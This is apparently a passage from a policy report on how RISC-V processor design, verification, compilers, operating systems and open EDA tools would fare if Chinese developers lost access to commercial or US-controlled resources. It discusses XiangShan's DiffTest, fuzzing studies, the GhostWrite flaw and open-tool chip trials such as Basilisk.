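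A core can pass the architectural tests and still have bugs. RISC-V International describes the tests as a minimal filter and warns designers not to substitute them for full verification. They mainly check that the designers understood each instruction. They contain few of the long, difficult instruction sequences that trigger bugs in a fast core, and they don't cover instructions added by a vendor.

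### How DiffTest works

In co-simulation, a core and a reference model run the same program, and a checker compares them after each instruction. A wrong value then shows up at the instruction that produced it, whereas a signature might reveal it only after millions more. XiangShan's version is DiffTest, which Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Verification for Agile Processor Development*, described in detail:

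1. The core's designers add probes to its source code. The probes report each completed instruction and the contents of the registers.
2. A simulator runs the core's RTL on a test program.
3. Each time the core completes an instruction, DiffTest has the reference model execute it too. The model is usually NEMU, which the XiangShan team wrote, or Spike.
4. DiffTest compares the registers and stops at the first difference that the specification doesn't allow.

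The last step is the hardest, because the specification leaves designers some freedom. Suppose a timer interrupt arrives while XiangShan has many instructions in progress. XiangShan attaches the interrupt to the oldest instruction that it can safely interrupt, while a simple model takes it at the next instruction. The specification allows both, so DiffTest passes the timing of the core's interrupt to the model, which then takes the interrupt at the same point.

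Memory shared between cores needs another rule. If core A stores 7 at an address and core B then loads 7 from it, a model that simulates only core B still has the old value. DiffTest keeps a record of every store that has reached the caches. It finds the 7 in that record, accepts it, and corrects the model's copy. Xu and colleagues also found at least 120 permitted differences in the control registers of RISC-V's most privileged mode, which engineers can set in advance.

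These rules let one simple model serve many cores, but a rule that is too loose will hide a bug. For example, DiffTest accepts some page faults that the model doesn't predict, since a core may legally look up an address before an earlier update has taken effect. A core that raised such faults without a valid reason might pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that adding rules increases confidence in a core but never guarantees that it is correct.

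Simulation is also slow. A large core may run at only a few thousand cycles per second, and at 5,000 per second a test of a billion cycles takes more than two days. To debug a failure, engineers also want a waveform, a record of the signals over time. Recording one cuts XiangShan's simulation to about 8.5 percent of its normal speed, so the same test would take 27 days. DiffTest avoids recording the whole test by keeping two recent snapshots of the simulation in memory. When it detects an error, it goes back to a snapshot and records only from there.

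With these tools, the team found 33 bugs in NutShell, its smaller teaching processor. The team also publishes the tools. Volunteers use Python programs to test individual parts of Kunminghu through the *UnityChip For XiangShan Processor* project. A company that adopts XiangShan therefore gets the RTL and much of the verification suite, which few core vendors would hand over.

### Bugs in open cores

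The bugs that outside researchers still find show what this work missed. Most of these researchers use fuzzing, in which software generates large numbers of random test programs and looks for incorrect behaviour.

Earlier fuzzers were very inefficient. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) examined 500 tests from one of them and found that the median test executed only 1.7 percent of its random instructions before leaving its intended path. The Cascade fuzzer first runs a draft program on Spike to find the register values, then rewrites the program so that its jumps depend on them. If the core calculates anything incorrectly, the program is likely to jump to the wrong place and never finish, so Cascade doesn't have to compare registers after every instruction.

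Solt and colleagues tested six open cores, including CVA6, BOOM and Rocket, Berkeley's simpler in-order design. They found 37 new bugs in five of the cores. Some made a core hang, and others produced wrong values. Cascade also exposed a serious fault in Yosys, a free synthesis program, that turned correct RTL into the wrong circuit. A designer who relies on free tools therefore needs to check the tools' output as well as the core.

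*SimFuzz* (Lyu, Wu et al., 2026) tested XiangShan, which Cascade did not cover. It took 42 test programs from old bug reports on Rocket, BOOM and XiangShan and changed their instructions, except for the jumps. The altered programs exposed 17 bugs: four in XiangShan, one in BOOM, and twelve in NEMU, the reference model used to check XiangShan. All four XiangShan bugs were new and were later fixed.

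One of the four bugs involved an encryption instruction whose round number should not exceed 10. XiangShan and NEMU both accepted higher values, so comparing the two would never have revealed the bug. Rocket once had the same bug. Another of the four made RISC-V's advanced interrupt system, which matters for servers, unusable. Lyu and colleagues exercised at most 73 percent of the switching points they tracked in the design, so other bugs probably remain.

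### GhostWrite

*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) tested finished chips with T-Head's C910, the core that Alibaba published as OpenC910, and found a flaw named GhostWrite. It lets an ordinary program write any byte to any physical memory address, bypassing the protection that isolates programs from each other.

Their method needs neither RTL nor a reference model. A server sends the same short sequence of instructions to processors from several makers, which run it under Linux, and reports any processor whose results differ from the others'. The researchers tested eight processors from T-Head, SiFive and SpacemiT. One sequence contained a vector store to an invalid address, using an instruction from a draft of the vector extension. The C906 rejected the address, as it should, but the C910 continued without an error. The researchers then found that the C910 was treating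 the address as a physical one.

RISCover exposed the difference within a second of testing. The researchers then used the flaw to take full control of three C910 boards, each in under a second. The C920 has the same flaw. Because a manufacturer can't change the circuit in a finished chip, the only remedy is to switch off the vector unit, which slows memory copying on the C910 by up to 33 percent.

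The GhostWrite flaw is not in the RTL that Alibaba published, because the public version of the C910 has no vector unit. Thomas and colleagues ran Cascade on that version for 14 days with 64 processor cores and didn't find the flaw, and a customer who read every published line would not have found it either. To trust a chip with an "open" core, the buyer needs evidence that the factory made it from the published files.

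The study also found instruction sequences that freeze T-Head's C906 and C908 and SpacemiT's X60. The C906 sequence uses one of T-Head's own instructions, and the other two use invalid encodings. Architectural tests would probably miss all three. The study found no comparable vulnerability in SiFive's cores, although the P550 accepts about 42 million undocumented instruction codes. Eight processors are too few to rank vendors. Alibaba designed the C910 around 2019, when it could still buy American verification tools freely, so access to them did not prevent GhostWrite.

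### Faster testing on FPGAs

An FPGA can run a core's design far faster than a software simulator, but engineers can see less of what happens inside the core. In *FERIVer*, Qin, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to get both speed and visibility from a cheap AMD chip that combines an FPGA with two Arm processors. The RISC-V core runs on the FPGA while a reference model runs on an Arm processor, and a small circuit compares their registers. When the registers differ, FERIVer reads the core's state and passes it to a slower simulator to produce a full waveform.

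FERIVer reached 5.31 million instructions per second and ran 20 to 35 times as fast as Verilator, the main free simulator. But Qin and colleagues tested only PicoRV32, a tiny core that fills less than 2 percent of the FPGA, with three small programs and errors they had planted. A core like Kunminghu would need a much larger FPGA and have far more internal state to read out.

*FASE* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addressed performance, not correctness. FASE runs an unfinished processor on an FPGA and sends requests for operating-system services to an ordinary computer, so designers can run real programs before they have built the rest of the chip. On most single-threaded programs, its measurements were more than 96 percent accurate against a complete system. Some of its developers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. The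 team, too, used an American FPGA board.

The institute behind XiangShan is moving its tests to FPGAs. In *TurboFuzz*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the fuzzer itself on the FPGA and reported finding real bugs up to 571 times faster than with software.

### What commercial suppliers add

Synopsys sells ImperasDV, which does roughly the same job as DiffTest. It compares a core with a commercial reference model that Synopsys maintains as the specification changes. Synopsys also sells STING, a test generator. According to the chip-industry site SemiWiki, STING puts the reference model's results inside each test program, so the core can check itself at full speed without waiting for a comparison after every instruction.

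Those programs run best on a hardware emulator, a cabinet of special chips that behaves like the customer's design. Emulators typically run at around a million cycles per second, so the billion-cycle test that took more than two days in simulation would take about 17 minutes. They also let engineers see much more of what happens inside the design than an ordinary FPGA does. Cadence's *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* (2026) says the company's Palladium machines offer recording and replay, and show full waveforms without engineers having to select signals beforehand.

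Formal tools such as Cadence's JasperGold try to prove that a property holds for every possible input. They work well on small, difficult blocks, but engineers have to write the properties, and a whole processor is usually too big to prove at once. *TheHuzz* (Kande, Crump and colleagues, 2022) compares its fuzzer's findings with JasperGold's and argues that fuzzing overcomes some of these limits. Free formal tools also exist for RISC-V. In August 2026 the start-up Ferrite Engineering released free software that checks a core's completed instructions against the specification (De Vile, 2026, *Martin Fink's Ferrite Engineering Lifts the Lid on 'Schrödinger's Instruction'*).

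Verification IP may be harder to replace. It consists of ready-made models of memory chips, PCIe devices and other equipment. The models exchange signals with the design and report violations of the relevant standard. A team developing only a core needs little verification IP, but a company building a server chip with DDR5 memory and PCIe lanes needs a great deal, and free versions are scarce.

| Job | Free tools | Established suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
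|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Verilator | Synopsys VCS, Cadence, Siemens | X-EPIC, UniVista |
| Reference model and checker | Sail, Spike, DiffTest | Synopsys ImperasDV | DiffTest is itself Chinese |
| Formal proof | Tools based on Yosys | Cadence JasperGold, Synopsys, Siemens | X-EPIC |
| Emulation and prototyping | Scripts for commercial FPGA boards | Cadence Palladium, Synopsys ZeBu and HAPS, Siemens Veloce | UniVista, X-EPIC |
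| Verification IP | Few | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | UniVista and others |

### The tools that XiangShan's team uses

XiangShan's engineers use a mix of free, American and Chinese tools. The *DiffTest* repository contains build files for Verilator, VCS and Palladium. *DiffTest-H* (2025), a later version from the same institutes, runs the core on a Palladium emulator or an FPGA while a server runs the reference model. The team's FPGA scripts in the change *feat(fpga_diff): support BOOM with shared AXI width (#192)* use AMD's Vivado and a system called UVHS, which is almost certainly UniVista's.

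The team depends least on the commercial simulator, VCS. According to XiangShan's *VCS Simulation Introduction*, the snapshot tool doesn't work with VCS, so the team's fastest debugging method requires free software. VCS is still useful for tasks that Verilator handles poorly, such as tracing the unknown values that circuits hold just after power-on. DiffTest's build files include an option for this.

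Emulation is a more serious dependency. UniVista and X-EPIC offer alternatives to Cadence's Palladium, but Chinese emulators have generally used large AMD FPGAs. The largest probably fall under 3A001 and already need a licence for export to China. Switching to a Chinese emulator may therefore only move the dependency from Cadence to AMD until Chinese companies can make FPGAs of similar size.

### AI-assisted verification

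Cheaper verification would weaken any refusal, and engineers already use AI for some of the work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI beyond trials, mostly to debug, write tests and analyse coverage (how much of a design the tests have exercised). Only 9 percent had integrated it across the whole process. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, and it relied on engineers' reports of use and benefits rather than bug counts.

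Researchers are now applying AI to the tasks that take the most expert time. *ISAAC* (2025), from China, combines a language model with FPGAs running in parallel. *HiFuzz* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to steer a fuzzer towards states that random changes rarely reach. AI could help small teams most, because they lack engineers to write tests and investigate failures. But it can't make a simulator run a billion cycles faster, so the need for FPGAs and emulators will last longer than the need for commercial test generators.

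Engineers in the Siemens survey named connecting AI to existing tools, data quality, and trust in the results as the main obstacles to using AI. Open projects have an advantage on data. XiangShan's RTL, tests and past bugs, for example, are all public. Lyu and colleagues found new bugs by altering old test programs, which shows the value of such records.

### The cost of losing commercial tools

A refusal would probably delay an established team by months. Suppose a server chip takes three years and verification accounts for half of that, or 18 months. If losing commercial tools made verification take 20 to 50 percent longer, the chip would be about four to nine months late. The percentages are assumptions, since no study has measured the effect of taking a team's tools away. XiangShan's developers would probably be near the lower end because they already have their own checker, fuzzer and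 debugging tools.

A start-up that needs verification IP for several interfaces could lose more. It might also manufacture the chip after too little testing and have to pay for another run, which usually adds several months and requires a new set of masks. A refusal would matter least for a small microcontroller, which free simulators and a modest FPGA can test thoroughly.

There is strong evidence that free tools find serious bugs, even in mature cores, but much weaker evidence that they find enough of them. Fuzzing studies can't count the bugs they miss. XiangShan's working chips don't settle the question either, because its engineers had VCS and Palladium as well as Verilator. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that a product can fail even after its blocks have passed every test and proof, because of faults in how hardware, firmware and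 power management work together. Engineers look for such faults by running real software on the whole design for long periods, so a refusal that covered emulators and large FPGAs would do more damage than one limited to simulators.

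## Code and release records: compilers, operating systems and libraries

A RISC-V chip that has passed its tests still needs a compiler, an operating system and thousands of libraries before customers can use it. Most of this software is open source, and because it is published, the EAR does not cover it. A government that wanted to withhold it would have to target the people who write and approve it.

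| Software | What it does | Terms | Who approves changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | Compiles C, C++ and other languages | GNU General Public License, version 3 | Maintainers under a steering committee |
| LLVM | Compiles C, C++, Rust and others | Apache License 2.0, with exceptions | Developers with commit rights, on GitHub |
| Linux kernel | Runs the hardware for other programs | GNU General Public License, version 2 | Maintainers of each part, then Linus Torvalds |
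| ROCm | Runs calculations on AMD graphics processors | Mostly open licences | AMD |
| CUDA | Does the same on Nvidia's | Proprietary | Nvidia |
| Certified compilers and debuggers | Build and test safety-critical software | Proprietary | Their vendors |

### Who writes the compilers

Companies coordinate much of their compiler work through RISE (RISC-V Software Ecosystem), a Linux Foundation project. In its list of compiler projects, RISE credits Rivos, Intel and Ventana with GCC's basic auto-vectorisation, which turns an ordinary loop into vector instructions such as `vadd.vv`. Google, Rivos and Ventana improved the operations that stop two cores from changing the same data at once. All four companies are American, so this list alone suggests that the US government could influence GCC's RISC-V support.

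Chinese records show a different mix of contributors. In November 2024 Chen, of the PLCT compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, listed who had submitted support for ten recent groups of RISC-V instructions and features to GCC and its companion tools. Nine of the ten had at least one Chinese submitter, usually the Institute of Software but also T-Head, ESWIN and RiVAI. Six of those nine also had a submitter from outside China, such as SiFive or Ventana. Neither list is a fair sample, because RISE tracks its own members' projects and PLCT had reason to choose features it had worked on. Together, though, they show that engineers in China and elsewhere wrote GCC's RISC-V support, often working on the same feature.

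*从 LLVM 的发展历史看未来趋势* ("Future Trends from the History of LLVM"), by Wang and Qiu, described PLCT's goals as training 10,000 compiler specialists and being able to lead the development of major software infrastructure. The laboratory also looks for weaknesses in existing compilers. *LLVM vs. GCC on RISC-V Using SPEC CPU Benchmarks* (Li, Liao and Qiu, 2025) compared the size of the programs that each compiler produces and the number of instructions they execute. If China ever needed its own version of GCC or LLVM, PLCT would be an obvious choice to maintain it.

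*Comparing RISC-V compilers* (2025), by the British compiler company Embecosm, found that nearly three times as many engineers, from twice as many companies, had contributed to LLVM's Arm support as to its RISC-V support. Embecosm called this a tragedy of the commons, since most of RISC-V International's more than 4,000 members leave the work to others. Chinese chip companies do contribute. In December 2025, Zhuang (2025), in *[clang] [llvm] [RISCV] Add SpacemiT A100 processor definition (PR #174052)*, submitted descriptions of SpacemiT's A100 and X100 cores so that programmers could select either core by name and have LLVM use that core's features.

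### Who maintains Linux for RISC-V

Two employees of American companies maintain the RISC-V part of the Linux kernel. *Topics in RISC-V Linux kernel maintenance* (Walmsley and Dabbelt, 2026), a conference session in Prague, lists the two as working for SiFive and Google. Walmsley took on the job in September 2025 at Dabbelt's request, offering in *Helping out with arch/riscv maintenance* (2025) to help "for a little while". He was still sending RISC-V changes to Torvalds in July 2026.

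With so few maintainers, delays are likely even without government involvement. In April 2026 the RISC-V maintainer apologised to Torvalds for sending the changes for Linux 7.1 "much later than I or you would like", in a message quoted in an automatic mailing-list reply (patchwork-bot+linux-riscv, 2026).

Much of the work waiting for these maintainers concerns Chinese chips. The RISC-V kernel mailing list's *February 2026 Archives by subject* (2026) contains 1,225 messages, including patches for chips from SpacemiT, Sophgo and Canaan. Engineers at Alibaba sent changes to the code that controls which memory each device can reach. Another patch series enables the kernel to recognise more of the features that RVA23 requires.

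Chinese companies also contribute to the rest of the kernel. Huawei employees wrote 260 sets of changes for Linux 6.19, or 1.8 percent of the total, compared with 200 from Arm, according to LWN, a news site for kernel developers. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019.

### RISE and its Chinese test machines

Nine companies have members on RISE's governing board. Six are American (Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Red Hat, SiFive and Tenstorrent), two are Taiwanese (Andes and MediaTek), and one is Chinese (Alibaba's DAMO Academy). RISE hires contractors for work that no member would do alone, and pays outside developers €500 to €3,000 for porting useful programs to RISC-V.

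RISE has funded work that made code run faster on a Chinese processor. It paid the Spanish software cooperative Igalia for eight months of work to improve LLVM. Igalia's *Boosting RISC-V Application Performance* (2025) reported that the changes cut running time by up to 15 percent on programs from the SPEC CPU2017 suite. The test processor was SpacemiT's X60, according to *The RISE Project* (Henry and Egge, 2026).

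RISE also lends RISC-V computers to open-source projects, which use them to test every change automatically. By June 2026 they had run 24,000 jobs for 116 organisations. Some of the computers contained SpacemiT's K3 chip or Alibaba's A210, and Alibaba donated the first boards in a separate collection. If a US rule stopped American companies from working with Chinese ones on RISC-V software, American developers would lose some of their test hardware.

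Libraries need the most work, because there are so many of them. Henry and Egge counted 79 Python projects that RISE had made available for RISC-V. Python's public index lists hundreds of thousands of projects, although many of them contain no processor-specific code. Scientific software is further along. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) cites an estimate that applications already ported to RISC-V account for about a third of the running time on supercomputers.

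### What contribution counts leave out

*Measuring the Health of the LLVM Community* (Bennett, 2025) describes how Embecosm counts contributors and their organisations. A script lists everyone who wrote a change between two releases and identifies organisations by email domain. It then drops general services such as Gmail and any domain with only one contributor. For LLVM 20, this gave 1,571 people and 70 "corporate" domains.

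An email address is weak evidence of who employs an engineer or pays for the work. Walmsley works for SiFive but writes from a kernel.org address. Changes by Igalia's engineers would be credited to Igalia, though RISE's members paid for them. A Chinese engineer who uses a personal address is not counted under any company. LWN matches developers to employers in other ways, but still had to label 9.8 percent of the changes in Linux 6.19 "unknown".

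The number of changes is also a poor measure of their importance, because correcting a spelling mistake and adding a vectoriser can each count as one change. Only 63 of LLVM 20's contributors, or 4 percent, made more than one change a week, and losing a few of them could matter more than losing hundreds of occasional contributors. The counts exclude code that companies keep to themselves. For export policy, the most important question is how quickly somebody else could take over an engineer's work, and the counts do not measure that.

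### Keeping a separate copy

Anyone can download the complete source code and history of GCC, LLVM or Linux with one command. The licences let them change the code and distribute the result, so a Chinese company could keep building compilers from its own separately developed copy, called a fork, even if every American maintainer refused to deal with it. Huawei already maintains its own compiler derived from LLVM.

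A fork can keep importing changes from the main version, because those are public too, but this gets harder as the two diverge. A participant in the LLVM forum thread *Announcement* put LLVM's rate at about 100 changes a day. The kernel changes faster. According to RISC-V International's *Full-Fat, Kernel-Ready* (2025), developers add, remove or modify about 12,800 lines a day. Most of these changes concern other hardware, and a RISC-V company can import them easily. Changes to code that the company has also altered are harder to import.

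Nokia spent a year developing its own copy of the Linux kernel for an early tablet, then faced hundreds of conflicting changes when it tried to catch up with the main kernel. Jeffrey Osier-Mixon of Red Hat told RISC-V International that many RISC-V vendors were making the same mistake, some with kernels more than two years old and hundreds of drivers they had never submitted to the main kernel.

A fork's developers also lose outside review of their own changes. In February 2026, a small addition describing the power supply for a USB circuit in SpacemiT's K1 led to nine messages between four people. Reviewers of compiler code often have experience that is hard to replace. Peter Bergner, who leads compiler work at RISE (2026), led IBM's GCC and toolchain work for Linux on its Power processors for 20 years. China has experienced compiler engineers too, but importing and checking foreign changes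 would take time they could otherwise spend on new features.

The greatest loss would be no longer having code accepted into the main version of Linux. When Torvalds accepts a driver, it reaches Ubuntu, Red Hat and other Linux distributions with the next kernel, and other developers update it when they change the surrounding code. A company with a fork has to persuade each distribution to add its code, or supply customers with its own operating system. That would be tolerable for the maker of a camera that runs one fixed program, but much worse for a server company whose customers expect to install any standard version of Linux. If maintainers refused to review its patches, the server company would probably have higher costs and fewer foreign customers, but it could still sell a working server in China.

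### The removal of Russian maintainers

Some developers have already lost their roles as Linux maintainers because of sanctions. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, removed about a dozen people from its list of maintainers, most with Russian email addresses, citing only "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds supported the change and refused to reverse it.

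James Bottomley, another senior developer, later passed on the lawyers' explanation. The restrictions applied to people whose employer was on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN), or was owned or controlled by a company on it. These people could not be maintainers, and other developers could work with them only in limited ways. Anyone removed by mistake could return by documenting that their employer was not covered.

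The removed maintainers' code stayed in the kernel, and Russians could still download new versions. In August 2026, a mirror on the .su domain, which is administered from Russia, carried the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/arch/riscv, branch v6.18.48* (2026), including a RISC-V fix that a Huawei engineer had written that month.

Huawei's engineers can still take part because the company is on the Entity List, whose restrictions do not apply to published code. SDN sanctions would prohibit most dealings with the company itself, including services. The law behind most US sanctions exempts published information, but the Treasury applies that exemption only to works that already exist, so helping a sanctioned company write new code may be illegal.

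If the Treasury put Alibaba or the Institute of Software on the SDN list, their engineers would probably lose their positions in American-led projects. For example, Sun Yuechi of the Institute of Software became the RISC-V maintainer of DPDK, a library for fast networking, in November 2025 (RISE, 2025). But listing Alibaba would also cut it off from banks and suppliers around the world, which is a very large step to take to slow compiler patches.

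### CUDA and ROCm

Many AI servers combine a general-purpose processor, the host, with graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic. On a server with Nvidia graphics processors, the host needs Nvidia's CUDA software to send them work. Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel driver but not of CUDA's main libraries, which it supplies already compiled for particular instruction sets. If Nvidia stopped producing a RISC-V version, nobody else could compile one.

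Nvidia announced in 2025 that it was porting CUDA to RISC-V. RISC-V International's annual report attributes the timing to RVA23, which gave Nvidia one target instead of many slightly different processors. *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers with CUDA, Nvidia links* (Li, 2026) reports that by August 2026 SiFive was presenting its BigSky development server as a way to use CUDA on RISC-V.

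The threat of losing CUDA matters to a Chinese server company only if it can buy Nvidia's graphics processors. Withholding the software adds little where US rules already block the chips. If the chips are available, an AI company refused CUDA for RISC-V could put them in an x86 or Arm server, so the refusal would hurt the company selling RISC-V hosts much more than the one training AI models.

AMD's alternative, ROCm, is largely open source, so outsiders can adapt it to a new host. In September 2026 SiFive and AMD ran a small Google language model on a BigSky server with AMD graphics processors. AMD called the demonstration "an early step" in the companies' announcement, which Design & Reuse reproduces as *SiFive and AMD Collaborate to Optimize AMD ROCm on RISC-V Datacenter Servers*. The companies gave no speed figures. A Chinese designer could attempt the same port without AMD's help, but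 would still need AMD's graphics processors and the closed firmware that runs on them.

### Certified compilers and debuggers

A compiler bug can turn correct source code into a program that releases a car's brakes. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, a manufacturer has to justify its confidence in the tools it uses. It usually buys a compiler whose vendor has tested a specific version, documented the known bugs and obtained a certificate from an outside assessor such as TÜV SÜD. The certificate does not cover later versions or copies the customer has modified.

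Several of the main suppliers of tools for safety-critical software are European, including IAR in Sweden and HighTec and Lauterbach in Germany, while Green Hills is American. HighTec and SiFive announced a partnership on automotive and industrial RISC-V software in May 2026. Infineon, the largest maker of car chips, plans to move its automotive microcontrollers to RISC-V. If only the US refused to supply these tools, a Chinese car-chip company would still have other suppliers. If European governments joined in, the company could test one fixed version of GCC or LLVM and assemble the safety evidence itself. That would take much more work than downloading the compiler, and foreign carmakers might be slow to accept the result.

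### openRuyi and incompatible extensions

China is also building its own Linux distribution for RISC-V. The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented openRuyi in March 2026 together with RuyiSDK, a set of development tools. Wu Yanjun, deputy director of the academy's Institute of Software, said openRuyi was designed for RISC-V from the start, unlike systems adapted from other processors.

The news article *China's RISC-V push hits a new milestone* reports that the academy called openRuyi the first native RISC-V operating system to support RVA23. Whether it was first depends on what counts as native, because Canonical had released an RVA23 version of Ubuntu in October 2025. openRuyi makes Chinese companies less dependent on Canonical or Red Hat for packaging and updates, but they still depend on the international projects whose code it packages.

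Two companies whose chips both support RVA23 may still add their own instructions that give the same bit pattern different meanings. A program that uses one company's added instructions may stop with an error or silently calculate the wrong result on the other's chip, unless it checks which processor it is running on. Developers then have to maintain several versions of the program or avoid the added instructions.

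Chinese companies acknowledged the fragmentation of RISC-V software at the October 2026 RISC-V China Summit. 冀's article on the event described the incompatible extensions as technical "dialects". Meng Jianyi, chief scientist of Alibaba's DAMO Academy, called the situation "phased fragmentation" and expected common platform specifications to unify the software, but not soon. Alibaba's T-Head contributed to the problem by building processors around a draft of the vector extension that differs from the final version, so vector programs compiled for those chips often don't run on newer ones.

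Chinese companies are trying to limit the damage by submitting their code to the main projects. SpacemiT has contributed its work on virtualisation and platform standards for the V100 server chip, and with foreign partners it gives developers remote access to test hardware. If American maintainers had to reject such contributions, Chinese companies could agree on a shared fork, perhaps built around openRuyi. They would then have to decide together which extensions to support, which Linux and compiler maintainers now partly decide for them.

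## Engineering trials: building a RISC-V chip without commercial design software

A designer with a tested core and a working compiler still needs EDA software to turn the RTL into a layout. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell this software, but there are free alternatives. Yosys does synthesis, and OpenROAD, which began at the University of California, San Diego, with US defence research money, does most of the layout. Both are published, so the EAR do not cover them. Several teams have built or laid out RISC-V chips with free tools, and their results give some idea of what a designer would lose without commercial software.

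### From RTL to layout

| Step | What the software does | Foundry data it needs | Free tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Turns RTL into a network of standard cells | Speed, size and power of each cell | Yosys with ABC |
| Floorplan | Positions memory blocks, pins and power lines | Block dimensions, metal layers | OpenROAD, iEDA |
| Placement | Gives every cell a position | Cell outlines | OpenROAD, iEDA |
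| Clock tree | Builds the network that carries the clock signal | Delays of cells and wires | OpenROAD, iEDA |
| Routing | Draws the other wires | Minimum widths and spacings | OpenROAD, iEDA |
| Timing analysis | Checks that signals arrive within a clock cycle | Resistance and capacitance of the wires | OpenSTA, iEDA |
| Rule checks | Finds shapes the factory cannot print, and compares the layout with the circuit | The foundry's rule files | KLayout, Magic, Netgen |

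These steps depend on one another. Cells placed close together need shorter wires, but packing them too tightly leaves no room for the wires. The clock signal has to reach every storage cell at almost the same moment. When timing analysis shows that a signal arrives too late, the software enlarges or moves some cells and draws the wires again.

In the first part of synthesis, Yosys translates the RTL into generic gates and needs nothing from the foundry. Every later step uses the process design kit, which foundries normally give only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A few foundries have published kits for older processes, including SkyWater and the German institute IHP at 130 nanometres and GlobalFoundries at 180. For other processes, a foundry can stop a designer by withholding the kit, even if all the software is free.

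Rule checks are the hardest step to do with free tools, because foundries write their rule files for particular commercial programs. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a small RISC-V chip for Pragmatic Semiconductor's flexible, non-silicon process. The team did the whole layout with OpenROAD but had to use commercial tools for the final checks because no free program could read Pragmatic's rule files.

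### Basilisk

The most thorough trial of free tools so far is Basilisk, a 64-bit RISC-V chip from ETH Zurich that runs Linux. Its RTL, cell library, process kit and design software are all open. It uses the CVA6 core and is equivalent in complexity to 2.7 million two-input gates. IHP manufactured the 34 mm² chip on its 130-nanometre line. In *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) measured a clock speed of 62 MHz at the normal 1.2 volts and up to 102 MHz at 1.64 volts. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) still calls the chip the largest design completed with open tools from end to end.

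The free tools did badly at first. With the flow that the group had developed for an earlier chip, synthesis gave a clock speed of only 33 MHz. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from Basilisk*, described three changes that raised it to 77 MHz:

- When the RTL picked one item out of a list, Yosys built a circuit that could start reading at any bit, including positions between items. A simpler selector cut the logic area by 22 percent and raised the speed to 37 MHz.
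- Yosys had not been passing the cells' real delays to ABC, the program that optimises the gates, so ABC had treated all cells as equally fast. The team corrected this and added a library of small, pre-optimised circuits. The speed rose to 71 MHz.
- The slowest path ran through the floating-point unit, which multiplies two 53-bit numbers and then adds two more. A faster arrangement of adders shortened it by 9 percent.

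The old flow also left hundreds of rule violations in the layout, which the team removed by changing the power grid, using fewer and larger memory blocks, and adjusting OpenROAD's settings. Further tuning shrank the chip from 39 to 34 mm². Much of the original gap therefore came from specific faults that a skilled team could find and repair, and the repairs are now public. A simple microcontroller called MLEM reused Basilisk's flow and reached 80 MHz in silicon.

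The group also ran the Basilisk design through a commercial synthesis tool. The smallest area and the shortest critical path from the free tools were within 50 percent of the commercial result. The fastest version from the free tools had a calculated speed of 97 MHz, so the commercial version could have reached about 145 MHz (97 × 1.5). This comparison covers only synthesis, not any further loss in placement and routing. Sauter and colleagues attributed the commercial tools' lead to larger libraries of ready-made circuits and to synthesis that takes timing and the later layout into account.

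A second comparison is more favourable but weaker, because it involves two different chips. The longest path in the finished Basilisk passes through 51 gates, 11 percent more than the 46 in a related ETH chip that the group made with commercial tools.

The Basilisk team still used commercial software to calculate the speed of the circuits that Yosys produced. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compared free and Cadence tools on chips for particle physics, and found that only the commercial environment could simulate the finished circuit with its actual delays. Scripts released with *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (Jiang, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) should make such comparisons easier. They can run a design through free tools, commercial tools or a mixture of the two and report the results in the same format. Three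 of the four researchers work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the fourth, Andrew Kahng, is at the university where OpenROAD began.

### iEDA and One Student One Chip

China has its own free layout software, iEDA. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen develops it with the two Beijing institutes behind XiangShan. Li, Tao and colleagues (2023) reported in *iEDA* that they had used it to tape out three RISC-V chips of 700,000 to 1.5 million gates. One is a simple core with a five-stage pipeline, made on a 110-nanometre process, and it had already started up successfully. The other two have 11-stage pipelines and support Linux. The team had sent one to a 110-nanometre factory and the other to a 28-nanometre factory, and expected both back by May 2023.

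The same Beijing institutes support One Student One Chip, the teaching programme that produced NutShell. Students in the programme design a RISC-V core and can have it manufactured. Li and colleagues don't say whether the three chips were student designs. They also give no clock speeds or areas, so the trial shows that iEDA can produce a layout that a factory will accept, but not how good the layout is.

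iEDA also covered only part of the design process. It starts from a finished network of gates, so the team used Yosys for synthesis. They used commercial tools for the final analysis and rule checks. At the time, iEDA had no rule checker. The 28-nanometre chip is still important evidence for export policy, because 28 nanometres is fine enough for many of the controllers and single-board computers that use RISC-V today.

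### Slice-1 and other recent designs

Slice-1, which the developer Fursoy released in November 2026, is a more ambitious core than CVA6. It is a 64-bit out-of-order design that can start two instructions per cycle, and Fursoy's *fursoy-cpu* lists the vector extension among its features. Fursoy expects it to run at 500 MHz on a 45-nanometre process. *Fursoy's Slice-1 Is a Fully-Open 64-bit RISC-V Chip Design* (Halfacree, 2026) reports that the core had started Linux only in simulation and that Fursoy had not yet tried it on an FPGA.

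The 500 MHz figure comes from synthesising eight of the core's blocks with the Nangate cell library, which researchers use for experiments but no factory manufactures. Fursoy has not published an area. A complete layout would probably be slower, since signals also take time to travel between the blocks. Basilisk's speed fell 19 percent, from 77 MHz after synthesis to 62 MHz in silicon.

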